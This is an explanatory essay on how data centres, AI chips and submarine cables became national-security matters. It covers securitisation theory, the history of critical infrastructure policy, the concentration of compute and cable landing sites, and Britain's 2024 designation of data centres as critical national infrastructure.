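# How data centres, AI chips and submarine cables became matters of national security

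## What securitisation and critical infrastructure mean

A data centre is a building full of computers that store and process data for people elsewhere, along with the power supply, cooling and network links that keep those computers running. One building may serve a bank, a hospital and a film-streaming service at once. Some newer data centres exist mainly to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models, and these use far more electricity because they contain thousands of specialised processors that work in parallel. These processors, or AI chips, are among the most advanced chips in production. A handful of firms design them, and even fewer can manufacture them. Submarine cables link data centres and their users across the sea. Each cable is a bundle of glass fibres in a protective sheath, and the fibres carry data as pulses of light between landing stations, the buildings on shore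 where the cable joins the land network. Nearly all data that crosses an ocean travels by cable rather than satellite.

Private companies own most data centres, AI chips and submarine cables, and governments long dealt with them mainly through planning permission, trade rules and telecommunications regulation. Since about 2020, ministers and officials in many countries have come to describe the loss of this equipment as a threat to the state. Understanding this change requires two terms. Securitisation comes from the academic study of international relations, and critical infrastructure comes from government emergency planning. The terms developed separately and fit together less well than one might expect.

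### How an issue becomes a security issue

Securitisation is the process by which people come to treat an issue as a threat to survival that justifies measures outside normal politics. The word has an unrelated meaning in finance, where it refers to bundling loans into tradable assets. Ole Wæver, a Danish scholar of international relations, set out the idea in 1995 and developed it most fully with Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Scholars call them and their collaborators the Copenhagen School, after the city where their research institute was based.

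Securitisation theory grew out of a dispute over how broad the subject of security should be. Traditionalists limited it to armies and the use of force, while their opponents wanted to include the economy, the environment and the survival of cultures. Wæver sympathised with the second camp but saw that, without a principle for deciding what to include, security would eventually cover all of politics. He therefore defined security by what people do when they invoke it, whatever the topic. He borrowed from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who had pointed out that some utterances perform an act, as when a person makes a promise by saying "I promise". Wæver thought the word "security" worked in the same way. *Securitization and the Construction of Security* (McDonald, 2008) quotes him as writing that a representative of the state who utters the word claims "a special right to use whatever means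 necessary" to block some development.

The 1998 version has five parts, all of which appear in the American case for invading Iraq in 2003. The securitising actor is whoever makes the claim, in this case George W. Bush and his officials. The referent object is what the actor presents as threatened and as having a right to survive, which was the United States and its people. The existential threat is a danger to that object's existence, and Bush said it came from ready-to-use weapons of mass destruction held by Saddam Hussein. The audience is those whose agreement the actor needs, here Congress and American voters. Extraordinary measures are steps the audience would not accept in normal politics, such as emergency powers, secrecy or, in 2003, a preventive war. *'Securitization' revisited* (Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, 2016) opens its review of the literature with this case. Most Americans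 accepted the claim, and inspectors later found no stockpile of these weapons. The case still counts as a securitisation because the theory concerns how something comes to be accepted as a threat, whether or not the claim is true.

What counts as an existential threat depends on the referent object, the thing said to be threatened. A state can lose its sovereignty or territory. A company can go bankrupt, but Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde noted that people in a market economy expect firms to come and go, so a firm's failure is seldom treated as a security matter. They found that middle-sized collectives, above all states and nations, make the most durable referent objects. Few people will therefore treat the loss of an Amazon data centre as a threat to survival unless the data centre is linked to a larger object.

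Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde (1998) placed public issues on a scale. At the bottom are issues the state does not deal with at all. Next are politicised issues, which governments make decisions about, spend money on and argue over. At the top are securitised issues, which officials handle quickly and may break ordinary legal and social rules to address. Hansen and Nissenbaum (2009), in *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School*, objected that the bottom category was practically empty because the state regulates almost everything. They redefined it to hold issues that attract little political or media attention and that specialists settle by consensual, technical means. Data centres and cables belonged to this category for much of their history.

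A claim that something valued faces an existential threat and needs exceptional protection is only a securitising move. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde wrote in 1998 that "the issue is securitized only if and when the audience accepts it as such". The claim must win enough support to make emergency steps legitimate, but nobody has to take those steps. Stritzel (2007) quotes a later definition by Buzan and Wæver in which success enables "a call for urgent and exceptional measures", so even the call may be enough. A move is more likely to succeed if the speaker follows the usual plot of a security argument (a mortal danger, a point of no return and a way out), if the speaker holds a position of authority, and if the alleged threat resembles things that have done harm before. The theory focuses more on what the claim does than on why somebody makes it, so it treats a minister who sincerely fears sabotage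 much the same as one who wants a bigger budget.

A successful securitisation cuts debate short, and Wæver regarded it as a failure of normal politics. In the long run, the Copenhagen School preferred desecuritisation, which moves an issue off the security agenda and back to ordinary politics, regulation or commerce.

### What the critics changed

The original theory was weakest in its account of the audience. Thierry Balzacq argued in 2005 that a speaker succeeds by fitting the message to listeners' existing feelings, needs and interests, in favourable circumstances. He called the Copenhagen position "internalist", because it holds that the words themselves can change a situation, and his own "externalist". Copenhagen School scholars could reply that their three favourable conditions already cover circumstances. Wæver has granted that an argument can be powerful in one period and absurd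 in another, and has admitted that the term "audience" needs a better definition. He and Buzan have maintained that security has one underlying logic wherever people invoke it, a claim that critics such as Felix Ciută and Claire Wilkinson still reject.

Later scholars made the concept of the audience easier to apply by dividing it into types. Mark Salter separated popular, elite, technocratic and scientific settings, each with its own expectations of what makes a claim convincing. Paul Roe distinguished moral support from formal support, using the British decision to invade Iraq. Tony Blair failed to win over the public in 2003 but won the vote in Parliament, which was enough for war. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka therefore recommend looking for the "enabling audience", the one whose consent empowers somebody to act. They concede that nobody has a good test of acceptance. A change of policy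 is one possible sign, but policies change by degrees, and no one has said how much change is enough. Acceptance is slightly easier to trace for infrastructure than for most subjects, because statutes, licence refusals and budget lines leave a record, whereas the public mood has to be guessed at from polls and newspapers.

McDonald accepted that the theory was useful but criticised it as narrow in three ways. First, it focuses on speech, usually by political leaders, and so misses the images and the physical or bureaucratic acts through which people also learn what to fear. Second, it focuses on the moment of speaking and misses how a sense of threat can build up slowly over years. Third, it treats security only as the naming of threats, although people can also use the word in a positive sense. As an example of positive use, he cited Roxanne Lynn Doty's work on immigration, which found ways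 of talking about security that put migrants' needs first and do not cast them as a danger.

McDonald acknowledged that widening the theory creates problems. Images are ambiguous, and a broadcaster who shows the burning towers of the World Trade Center may have no emergency measure in mind. The original theory assumes that speakers know what they want, and its philosophy of language is hard to apply to photographs. One can go further than McDonald and argue that the theory is narrow partly by design, since Wæver devised it to stop security from meaning everything. McDonald's more modest demand, that scholars stop using securitisation as shorthand for every way people come to feel unsafe, is hard to dispute.

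A different challenge came from writers whom others call the Paris School, among them Didier Bigo and Jef Huysmans. *Security Practices* (Balzacq, Basaran and colleagues, 2010) describes this approach as a sociology of what security professionals do. On this view, police officers, border guards and intelligence analysts produce security in their daily work, through databases, forms and watch lists, and a minister's speech may come late or never. Bigo described how such professionals came to treat migration, asylum, terrorism and drug trafficking as a single continuum because the same people handled all of them with the same tools. Huysmans observed that computer networks and technical data often shape a political problem before any politician has framed it. Tugba Basaran studied airport waiting zones, where states hold people who have landed but have not legally entered, and found that governments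 had created them through ordinary law.

Basaran's finding is a problem for the Copenhagen School because it means that exceptional measures cannot be the test of whether securitisation has happened. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde partly foresaw this. They wrote that where a threat is persistent, urgency becomes institutional and nobody needs to dramatise it. In the Netherlands, for example, the dykes have priority without anyone having to make a speech. This explanation suits dykes, because everyone remembers or has heard about the floods, but it works less well for a list of assets that an official compiled and most citizens have never seen. The Paris approach handles the list better, but if any routine may count as making security, it becomes hard to say what does not.

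Desecuritisation has drawn criticism too, mostly for being underdescribed. Lene Hansen distinguished four ways an issue can leave the security agenda. Hostility may settle slowly into a relationship that both sides can live with, as it did for stretches of the Cold War. One threat may replace another. Politicians may resolve the underlying grievance. Or people may stop talking about the issue, which can leave those in danger with nobody to speak for them. Hansen and Nissenbaum also warn against "technification", which means presenting a problem as one that only specialists can solve, as though the solution were not political. An issue that passes from a national security council to a committee of engineers may look as if it has returned to normal, but it has not if outsiders still cannot contest the decisions.

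### Critical infrastructure as a policy category

Critical infrastructure means the assets and systems whose loss would seriously harm essential services, the economy or national security; each state sets the details by law or policy. The idea is older than the phrase and began as a way of choosing bombing targets. Lakoff (2020), in an essay for the Social Science Research Council, traces it to theorists of air power such as William Sherman, who wrote in 1926 that modern industry was a system of interlocking parts and so could be disrupted by attacking a few of them. In the Second World War, economists helped the Allied air forces identify those parts. Early in the Cold War, American planners used the same method to work out what the Soviet Union would target in the United States. Their Mobilization Plan D-Minus of 1957 sorted emergency action into eight categories: telecommunications, food,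 housing, industrial production, manpower, raw materials, power and fuels, and transportation. A national plan of 1964 added health, water and government operations. Collier and Lakoff, in *The Government of Emergency*, credit experts in obscure government offices with developing the underlying view of the nation as a set of vital and vulnerable systems, from the Depression onwards.

Lists of what to protect still resemble lists of what to attack. According to *The Cold War on Terrorism*, an article in *Homeland Security Affairs*, the current American definition of critical infrastructure is very close to what the air-war theorist John Warden called "organic essentials", the things without which an enemy's system collapses or cannot fight. A government that publishes what it most needs to protect therefore gives its enemies some indication of what is worth attacking.

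The word "critical" came into serious use in the 1990s, when worry about terrorism joined an older worry about ageing roads and bridges. In 1996 President Bill Clinton set up a commission on critical infrastructure protection. Its premise was that US dependence on information and communications technology had tied formerly separate systems together. *Critical Infrastructure*, in the policy magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*, calls the resulting danger the "technological domino effect". The commission reported in 1997 and identified eight systems: electricity, oil and gas, water, transport, telecommunications, banking and finance, the emergency services and government services. Lakoff stresses how much this list resembles the Cold War ones. But food, housing, raw materials, manpower and industrial production had been dropped, and banking had been added. The commission wanted to keep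 flows moving through networks, whereas the planners of 1957 had wanted to keep a bombed country fed and producing.

Clinton acted on the report in May 1998 with Presidential Decision Directive 63, which gave the government five years to become able to protect critical infrastructure against deliberate attack. The directive assigned each sector a lead agency, such as the Treasury for banking and finance, and encouraged companies to set up centres to share information about threats. The scheme relied on cooperation because companies owned most of the assets and federal power to regulate them was limited. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress defined critical infrastructure in the USA PATRIOT Act. *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, another *Homeland Security Affairs* article, quotes the definition, which covers systems and assets, "whether physical or virtual", so vital that losing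 them would have a debilitating impact on security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The new Department of Homeland Security took over the programme and published a national plan in 2006, revised in 2013, which still described voluntary collaboration as its main method.

The European Union defines critical infrastructure by the services that depend on it. Its first directive on the subject, in 2008, covered only energy and transport. The 2022 Critical Entities Resilience Directive, which replaced it, covers eleven sectors, including digital infrastructure. It defines critical infrastructure as whatever is necessary to provide an essential service, meaning one that is crucial for vital societal functions, economic activities, public health and safety, or the environment. The definition does not include national security, because that remains the responsibility of member states.

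The National Protective Security Authority publishes the British definition of critical national infrastructure. An asset qualifies if its loss or compromise could do major damage to essential services, taking into account loss of life and economic and social effects, or could significantly affect national security, defence or the functioning of the state. The definition includes the workers who operate the assets. The government designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in 2024.

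The three definitions would probably cover many of the same power stations, but officials have to argue differently under each. An American official has to show that losing the asset would cripple the nation, and a European Commission official that a service would stop. A British official can argue from harm to either a service or the state. Only the American and British definitions therefore prompt officials to discuss national security when deciding whether something is critical.

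### Why infrastructure fits the theory badly

Infrastructure is a derived referent object, meaning that people value it for what depends on it. A claim that a pumping station must survive, for example, is really a claim about the people who need its water. Hansen and Nissenbaum made this argument about computer networks. They argued that a speaker who wants to securitise a network must also invoke society, the economy or the state, because a breakdown gains political weight only through its effects on them. Securitisation in this field works by linking referent objects.

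In 1998, Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde considered hacking as a case in which the Pentagon tried to present attacks on critical infrastructure as a catastrophe. They dismissed it, saying it had "no cascading effects on other security issues". By 2009, Hansen and Nissenbaum thought this judgment was outdated. They pointed to Clinton's commission, a national cyberspace strategy under Bush and a NATO-backed cyber defence centre in Estonia.

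Hansen and Nissenbaum also used Estonia as their test case. In April and May 2007, after the government decided to move a Soviet war memorial out of the centre of the capital, Tallinn, floods of junk traffic knocked out the websites of the president, the parliament, several agencies, news media and the two largest banks. The defence minister called it a national security situation, and a government adviser said the country's independence was at stake. The foreign press took up the phrase "war in cyberspace". But NATO was the audience that mattered, and the allies did not accept the attacks as grounds for invoking Article 5, the alliance's mutual-defence clause. Estonian officials could not trace the traffic to the Russian state, and the attackers had not broken into the systems that run electricity, energy or transport. The allies did send technical teams, and over the next year NATO adopted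 a cyber defence policy. Hansen and Nissenbaum called this "at least a partially successful" securitisation, which seems fair, because the case depended on linking websites to banks and banks to national independence, and NATO accepted only some of those links.

Because the argument relies so heavily on the chain, speakers are tempted to lengthen it. Hansen and Nissenbaum use "hypersecuritisation" for scenarios in which one failure sets off others at once, until the power is out, the trains have crashed and the banks are empty. No such disaster had happened when they wrote, so people who warned of one could be accused of exaggerating, but they were also hard to refute because nobody could show that it would never happen. In *Beyond Cyber-Doom*, Sean Lawson compared such scenarios with the history of technology, military history and research on disasters, and concluded that it was unrealistic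 to expect an infrastructure failure to bring down a society. He thought these stories also encouraged bad policy, with too much control and centralisation. Infrastructure can still be important, but his argument shows that the claim that we could not survive without it needs evidence beyond the fact that many people depend on it.

In *Security That Matters* (2010), Claudia Aradau drew on European critical infrastructure policy to argue that infrastructure comes to count as critical through practices involving both language and physical things. Critics of securitisation had written about words and values, while infrastructure managers had written about passive equipment in need of protection. For example, a submarine cable's position on the seabed, the number of alternative routes and the time a repair ship takes to arrive all limit what anyone can plausibly claim about losing the cable,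 but someone still has to make the claim.

Governments usually designate critical infrastructure quietly, through a consultation, an annex or a written statement, whereas securitisation theory leads one to expect a leader who raises an alarm and suspends the rules. Collier and Lakoff (2015), in *Vital Systems Security*, argue that this is no accident, because governments can find and reduce the vulnerability of vital systems without extraordinary executive powers, and can prepare for emergencies and manage them as a normal part of constitutional rule. Collier (2018), in *'Security, Economy, Population'*, agreed with a colleague that the debate about emergency powers had focused too much on the measures that followed September 2001 and should also cover economic emergencies.

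The pattern is not universal. Canada ran a programme to protect its "vital points" under the War Measures Act. A post on the blog of the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) describes the programme as falling under the government's prerogative of exceptional emergency powers. The same list of bridges and power plants can rest on emergency law in one country and on routine administration in another, so a listing alone is weak evidence of securitisation in the Copenhagen sense. Better evidence is what the listing allows officials to do later, and whether they have had to justify it as a matter of survival.

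Private ownership complicates securitisation in a way the original theory hardly addresses. American policy has long held that companies know their own networks best and should share responsibility for them. Companies are therefore an audience for security claims, because a voluntary scheme needs their consent. They often make such claims too, since a firm that persuades officials its business is critical may gain protection or exemptions.

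### Five questions to put to a case

E-International Relations, a website for students, reduces the theory to three questions: security for whom, from what, and by whom. A slightly longer list is useful for infrastructure. Who speaks, and with what authority? What is to be protected, including the larger object behind the cable or building, and from what? Who must accept the claim before anything can happen? What measures follow, and would ordinary politics have allowed them? What else changes, including who gains, who loses, and whether the issue ever leaves the security agenda? The last question draws most on the Paris School and Hansen, because the lasting effects may lie in routines that nobody announced.

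The American response to Covid-19 shows how the questions apply outside computing. On 19 March 2020 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security, published a list of "essential critical infrastructure workers", which Lakoff has studied in detail. The list came first, but state governors' orders had more effect. On the same day Gavin Newsom, governor of California, ordered everyone in the state to stay at home except as needed to keep the federal critical infrastructure sectors running.

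Newsom's order sought to protect the health and wellbeing of Californians by protecting sixteen sectors, from food and agriculture to commercial facilities. The lockdown endangered those sectors as much as the virus did, since a complete one would have stopped the supply chain on which people under lockdown relied. The federal list was only advice, so it depended on the states' acceptance, and they adapted it freely. California added recreational cannabis, and the governor of Florida declared World Wrestling Entertainment an essential service. Companies and lobbies also pressed their own claims, and the National Rifle Association went to court to keep gun shops open.

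The stay-at-home order was plainly an extraordinary measure, but it exempted workers using a table of occupations of the kind emergency planners had drawn up for decades. The administrative category behind the table came from federal plans and had attracted little notice until the order made it the basis for deciding who could leave home to work.

By one estimate, the designation covered 50 to 60 million people. Many of them, in meat processing, farming and logistics, had no real choice about going in to work, so a measure meant to make systems safer put the people who ran them at greater risk. Disputes followed over protective equipment, extra pay and vaccine priority. The federal government classed teachers as critical infrastructure workers, which let states require them to teach on site. In late October, Vice President Mike Pence claimed essential worker status so he could keep campaigning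 after several of his staff had caught the virus.

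## Why the location of compute and cables gives states power

An official who warns that the country could lose a particular building or cable is more likely to be believed if it is in an exposed place, few others like it exist, and replacing it would take months. Strategic geography, the study of how location gives power, explains why some assets meet those conditions. Its early writers focused on land and sea. Alfred Thayer Mahan, an American naval officer, argued in 1890 that sea power depended on trade, overseas bases and control of narrow passages. His reasoning also applies to computing because data centres, chip factories and cables are heavy, expensive and fixed in place.

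The fixed location of a facility or cable determines whose law applies to it. A government can order a company on its territory to hand over records or switch off a service, and a data centre, unlike a cargo ship, cannot leave the jurisdiction. Location also determines whose weapons, anchors and divers can reach the asset. When many users depend on one site, control of it affects all of them, even though they have no say over it. Slow replacement makes this control more powerful because users cannot quickly recover from a loss. If customers could rebuild a lost facility in a week, a threat against it would have little value, but a new chip factory takes years, and a broken cable has to wait for one of a small number of repair ships.

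### The telegraph and August 1914

Britain had this kind of power over the submarine telegraph. Around 1900, British companies owned more than half the world's cable by length, and in 1902 a line across the Pacific completed the "All Red Line", a route round the globe that came ashore only on British-controlled territory. The government wanted redundancy as well as reach. According to the historian Paul Kennedy, a committee of defence planners reported in 1911 that an enemy would have to cut 49 cables to isolate Britain, 15 to isolate Canada and 7 to isolate South Africa.

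Other states noticed their dependence on British cables when Britain censored telegrams during the South African War of 1899 to 1902. Germany opened its own cable to New York via the Azores in 1900 and a second in 1904. These cables freed Germany from British companies, but they started at Emden, on the North Sea, and ran through the English Channel, within reach of British ships. A few hours after Britain declared war in August 1914, the Post Office cable ship *Alert* hauled up and cut five German cables in the Channel, including both lines to New York.

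Germany then relied on wireless, which anyone could overhear, and on neutral countries willing to carry its messages. In January 1917 its foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, used an American diplomatic cable to propose an alliance with Mexico against the United States. Because the line ran through London, British codebreakers were able to copy the message. Its publication helped bring America into the war.

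### Where compute, chips and cables are now

The United States has the largest share of AI compute on every available measure, though its share varies by measure. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) estimated that the United States held about 75% of the performance in its dataset in March 2025 and China about 15%, but the dataset covered only a fraction of the world's machines. Synergy Research Group, a market analysis firm, put the US share of hyperscale data centre capacity at 54% in 2025. Hyperscale data centres are very large sites that cloud companies run for many purposes besides AI.

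A data centre's location does not determine who controls it. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) draws on public reports of 775 data centre projects outside the United States, built or planned, up to the third quarter of 2024. American companies operated only 18% of the projects but 48% by investment value, because they ran the biggest ones. Among projects described as having AI uses, the American share of value was 56%. Domestic operators accounted for 11% of total value. The paper puts the foreign-operated share at about 53%, but that figure seems to count Chinese firms inside China as foreign, and its table implies about 49% without them.

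An operator's nationality matters because a state can claim authority over its own companies abroad as well as over its territory. Richardson and colleagues combined both kinds of authority to estimate that roughly 76% of world compute is within reach of American law. They assumed that 54% of world capacity is in the United States and that American companies operate 48% of the rest (0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48). They call this a rough initial estimate. Investment is a loose proxy for computing power, Chinese projects are hard to find in public reports, and the 54% covers only hyperscale sites. The American share could be higher, because 36% of the investment had no identified operator and some of that may be American. A legal claim also doesn't guarantee control, since the host government and the company can both resist it.

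The same study found that every AI project that disclosed its processors used American-designed ones. American designers still depend on factories in Taiwan, above all those of TSMC, which makes chips to other firms' designs. The Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group reported in 2024 that Taiwan had 69% of the world's capacity for logic chips below 10 nanometres in 2022, and South Korea had the other 31%. They forecast that Taiwan's share will fall to 47% by 2032 as new factories open in the United States, Europe and Japan. The often-repeated figure of 92% for Taiwan is from their 2021 report and refers to 2019.

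Data centres are also concentrated in a few places within countries. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) models the expansion of six American companies and finds that fewer than ten American states and foreign countries, led by Oregon, Virginia, Iowa, Texas and Ireland, would account for nearly two-thirds of the projected electricity demand. In Ireland, data centres could use almost half of local generation by 2030. The exact shares depend on assumptions about how fast each company builds, but there is little doubt that data centres cluster because of cheap power, good fibre connections and tax incentives.

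Cable manufacture is even more concentrated. Charukeshi Bhatt, an analyst at Carnegie India, wrote in 2026 that three companies have built about 90% of the cable length now in use: Alcatel Submarine Networks of France, SubCom of the United States and NEC of Japan. Their share of new orders may differ. Large technology companies used 10% of international cable capacity in 2012 and over 70% in 2022, according to the research firm TeleGeography.

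Cable landing sites form the tightest clusters. In Business Standard's *An oceanic task*, Monty Khanna, a retired Indian rear admiral, put about 13 of India's 18 cables on a six-kilometre stretch of beach at Versova in Mumbai. (The article elsewhere gives the national total as 17; Bhatt also counts 18.) Five of the seven systems that India is commissioning or planning will probably join the Mumbai cluster. The article reports a similar pattern in Brazil, where around 90% of cables land at Fortaleza. Companies prefer established landing sites because the station, inland fibre and customers are already there. At a new site, they would have to pay for the station and fibre without being sure of demand.

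### How hubs become weapons

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman proposed a theory of this pattern in their 2019 article *Weaponized Interdependence*. They argued that most economic networks develop hubs, a few points with far more connections than the rest, whereas many people had assumed that mutual dependence would spread power out. A newcomer gains most by connecting where everyone else already connects, so the best-connected point attracts the next connection too. Firms at the centre also get cheaper and better with scale. Hubs can therefore form without anyone planning them, and by the time governments notice, moving elsewhere has become expensive. Cable routes follow the same pattern. RCR Wireless News' *Twenty-thousand leagues under the sea* describes how European operators funnel data towards a few exchanges such as London and Amsterdam, even where they could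 use land routes.

A state with authority over a hub gains two powers. The first is to collect information about people who have never entered its territory, because so much traffic passes through the hub. Farrell and Newman called this the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch every cell. The second is to cut others off from the hub, which they called the chokepoint effect. Weaponised interdependence is the use of either power against other states or their citizens.

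SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, shows how states can use a network to gather information and to cut others off. SWIFT kept a copy of its records at a data centre in the United States, and after the attacks of September 2001 the American Treasury used subpoenas to search those records for terrorist finance. In 2012, after the European Union passed sanctions and the US Congress threatened its own, SWIFT disconnected many Iranian banks, which lost their usual means of arranging international payments.

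Farrell and Newman argue that a state can use a hub to watch or exclude others only if it has legal authority over the hub and the officials and laws to use that authority. In their account, the United States could spy through the internet companies on its soil but had few legal means of cutting other countries off from them. American export controls on AI chips have since given it the power to deny other countries the hardware that internet services run on. The theory covers physical attack less fully. A hub that lets its host watch or exclude others is a target for anyone who wants to hurt the host, and an attacker needs no legal authority over it.

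### Whether others can build around a chokepoint

The main objection is that a state weakens a chokepoint by using it, because its targets and others who fear being next start to look for alternatives. Farrell and Newman expected this. Richardson and colleagues raise the same objection to chip controls, which they say may lead other countries to adopt substitute technologies or rearrange their supply chains, while the companies subject to the controls lose sales. If the objection is right, a threat to use a chokepoint is most useful before the state carries it out.

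SWIFT reacted much as the objection predicts. When the American searches of its data became public in 2006, European politicians protested, and SWIFT opened a data centre in Switzerland so that messages within Europe no longer had to be stored in the United States. The Treasury lost access to part of the data. The United States recovered much of its power through negotiation, and in 2010 the European Union agreed to supply the data under a treaty with more safeguards.

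In 2014, after Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance, President Dilma Rousseff promoted a cable between Brazil and Portugal as a route to Europe that avoided the United States. The cable opened in 2021 and lands in Brazil at Fortaleza, where most of the country's other cables already landed. It therefore reduced Brazil's dependence on routes through the United States but increased its dependence on a single landing site. Germany had likewise created a new dependence when it ran its own cables through the Channel.

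These cases suggest that the objection holds better for companies and products than for places. A customer with enough time and money can find another supplier, but an island's coastline is fixed. Alternatives also take long enough to build that a state may get what it wants in the meantime. Surveillance may stay effective for longer than cutting off supplies, because a country notices at once when it loses its supply of chips but may not learn for years that someone is copying its messages.

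### What Britain would lose with its largest cables

Concentrating capacity in a few cables also leaves a state exposed. Two cables, both landing at Bude in Cornwall, provide about 75% of Britain's transatlantic capacity, and seven "might carry" about 93%, according to *Subsea telecommunications cables* (2025), a report by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy. The estimates came from Jeremy Steventon-Barnes, a former technology chief at the network company EXA Infrastructure, and the committee compared them with other sources.

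The Ukrainian news site LB.ua, reporting remarks by the former British frigate commander Tom Sharpe, turned the second number into 93% of all British internet traffic. The committee had warned against this reading. Its figure describes capacity, apparently transatlantic capacity alone, and much British traffic never leaves the country or goes only as far as Europe. *The United Kingdom’s Subsea Infrastructure* (Malcolm and Chapsos, 2026), a Coventry University report based partly on interviews with officials and companies, supports the more careful reading. It says that specific cables carry a large proportion of Britain's international data, but also that the network has redundancy built in.

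Losing the two largest cables would leave Britain with 25% of its transatlantic capacity, and losing the seven largest would leave 7%. The committee gives no share for the single largest cable, but these figures imply that losing it would leave between 28.6% and 62.5%. The upper limit applies if the two largest cables are equal, with 37.5% each. The lower limit follows because the second-largest cable must be at least as big as the third. Cables three to seven share 18%, so the third has at least 3.6%, and the largest can have at most 71.4%.

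The effect on users depends on how much of the capacity they were using. If demand of *d* units exceeds the *r* units of capacity that remain, *d* − *r* units of traffic must take another route. The table uses an illustrative demand of 50 units.

| Transatlantic cables lost | Capacity left (of 100) | Traffic that no longer fits (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 |
| Largest one | 28.6 to 62.5 | 0 to 21.4 |
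| Largest two | 25 | 25 |
| Largest seven | 7 | 43 |

If half the capacity is idle, losing one cable may cause no shortage. Losing two cables would cut off half the traffic, and losing seven would cut off 86%. At a lower demand of 25 units, losing two cables would cause no shortage, and losing seven would cut off 18 units.

Stranded traffic can still go through continental Europe and cross the Atlantic from there. The committee judged that Britain's links to Europe had enough capacity to carry all of it, and the government's planning relies on this. The Cabinet Office's *Total loss of transatlantic telecommunications cables* treats the loss of every such cable as unlikely because the system is generally resilient. In the 2025 edition of its risk register, the Cabinet Office expected adequate service to return within hours. TeleGeography's *Submarine Cable Frequently Asked Questions* reports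 roughly 200 cable faults worldwide each year, few of which people notice because networks spread their traffic over several cables.

That calculation is reassuring only if networks have the equipment and contracts to use the surviving fibre. Published capacity usually means what a cable could carry with the best equipment at each end. If only half the surviving capacity were switched on, losing two cables would leave 12.5 usable units at first instead of 25. Rerouting is automatic, but no organisation oversees all of it in the way the National Energy System Operator oversees electricity. When a cable between Orkney and the Scottish mainland broke in July 2025, some customers kept their service, some regained it after a delay and others had longer disruption, depending on their provider. European capacity is also concentrated, so an attacker who cut the continent's largest transatlantic cables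 as well would remove much of the alternative route.

Britain has about 64 cables, and ministers have cited the number as a sign of strength. About 50 are active, close to the 49 that planners in 1911 thought an enemy would have to cut. Counting cables made sense then, because one telegraph line carried roughly as much as another. The committee complained that the government still focuses on "having lots of cables" when two of them account for most of the Atlantic capacity.

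The length of any shortage depends on how quickly ships can repair the cables. The two main repair groups for the Atlantic could each send two ships to its northern part, and each ship can repair only one break at a time. The chairman of one group told the committee that a ship leaves port within 24 hours, and that a break in mid-Atlantic takes seven days to reach and ten to repair. If all seven cables broke there, four ships would repair the first four by about day 18. The other three would take ten more days plus the sailing time between breaks, so full service would return after about four weeks in good weather. Breaks close to shore take about a week each to repair. In a conflict, the ships would probably not sail without a naval escort.

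Witnesses disagreed about whether anyone would attempt such an attack. Chris Bryant, then the telecoms minister, told the committee it was "overegging this pudding" by studying a coordinated attack, though he later wrote that he took the threat extremely seriously. Malcolm and Chapsos found that government and industry see the danger differently, with some concern about "over-securitisation". The companies have a record of repairing accidental damage quickly but have little commercial reason to prepare for a war. In The Times' *How can we protect our undersea cables from sabotage?*, Sidharth Kaushal, a naval specialist at the Royal United Services Institute in London, said that an attacker who wanted to do Britain real harm would have to hit so many cables at once that it could no longer deny responsibility.

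## Britain's designation of data centres as critical national infrastructure

Malcolm and Chapsos found that cable companies have little commercial reason to prepare for a war. British officials had made a similar argument about data centres in December 2023, when the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) consulted the public on regulating them. In September 2024 the government designated data centres as critical national infrastructure, the same category as power stations and water supplies. The designation cost operators nothing, but officials had also wanted legal duties, and Parliament was still voting on the bill that contains them in late November 2026.

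### The consultation of December 2023

DSIT's *Protecting and enhancing the security and resilience of UK data infrastructure* (2023) listed cyber attacks, physical attacks, disloyal insiders, equipment failure and extreme weather as dangers. It also said that companies shared too little information with each other and with the government.

DSIT accepted that commercial pressure often produces high standards of security. But an operator weighs only its own possible losses, and the failure of one data centre can also stop a hospital, a payroll and a tax office. Because the harm to the country could be far greater than the harm to the company, an operator may sensibly spend less on protection than the country needs. Regulators already supervised some industries that rely on data centres, but their rules did not cover the risk created when many industries depend on the same sites.

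This argument applies to floods as much as to sabotage, and governments justify fire codes in much the same way. In his foreword, John Whittingdale, the Conservative minister responsible, also warned that so much valuable data would attract people who might threaten "the UK's national security, economy, or ways of life".

DSIT proposed that companies renting data centre space to others should register with a regulator, meet baseline security standards and report serious incidents. It promised only to explore designating data centres as critical national infrastructure, along with voluntary measures. The Labour government elected in July 2024 granted the designation first and left the duties to later legislation.

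### What operators received

Peter Kyle, the new technology secretary, announced the designation on 12 September 2024. It was the first since 2015, when the space and defence sectors gained the status. The UK government's press release that day, *Data centres to be given massive boost and protections from cyber criminals*, lists cyber attacks, IT blackouts and severe weather as threats but does not mention any foreign state. Ministers promised to protect NHS records, financial data and the photos on people's phones, and so protect patients and the economy.

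The government's main evidence was the CrowdStrike failure of summer 2024, which disrupted the software that 60% of GP practices used for appointments, prescriptions and health records. It said the failure had shown the "catastrophic impact" of such threats on people's lives. But a faulty update to a security program had crashed the computers running it, and better-protected data centres would not have prevented the crashes.

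The government's later examples fit only a little better. One is the heatwave of July 2022, when two data centres serving an NHS trust failed and took down most clinical IT at three hospitals. Another, described in Mondaq's *The UK Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*, is the ransomware attack on Synnovis, which runs pathology tests for the NHS. The attack led to about 11,000 cancelled appointments and cost taxpayers an estimated £32.7 million. Both cases show that hospitals depend on computers, and the heatwave shows that data centres can fail, but neither was a deliberate attack on a data centre.

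Under the designation, a team of senior officials would monitor and anticipate threats to the sector and coordinate access to the emergency services during an incident. Operators would also get priority access to security agencies such as the National Cyber Security Centre. The status also covers the cloud companies that use the buildings, including Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

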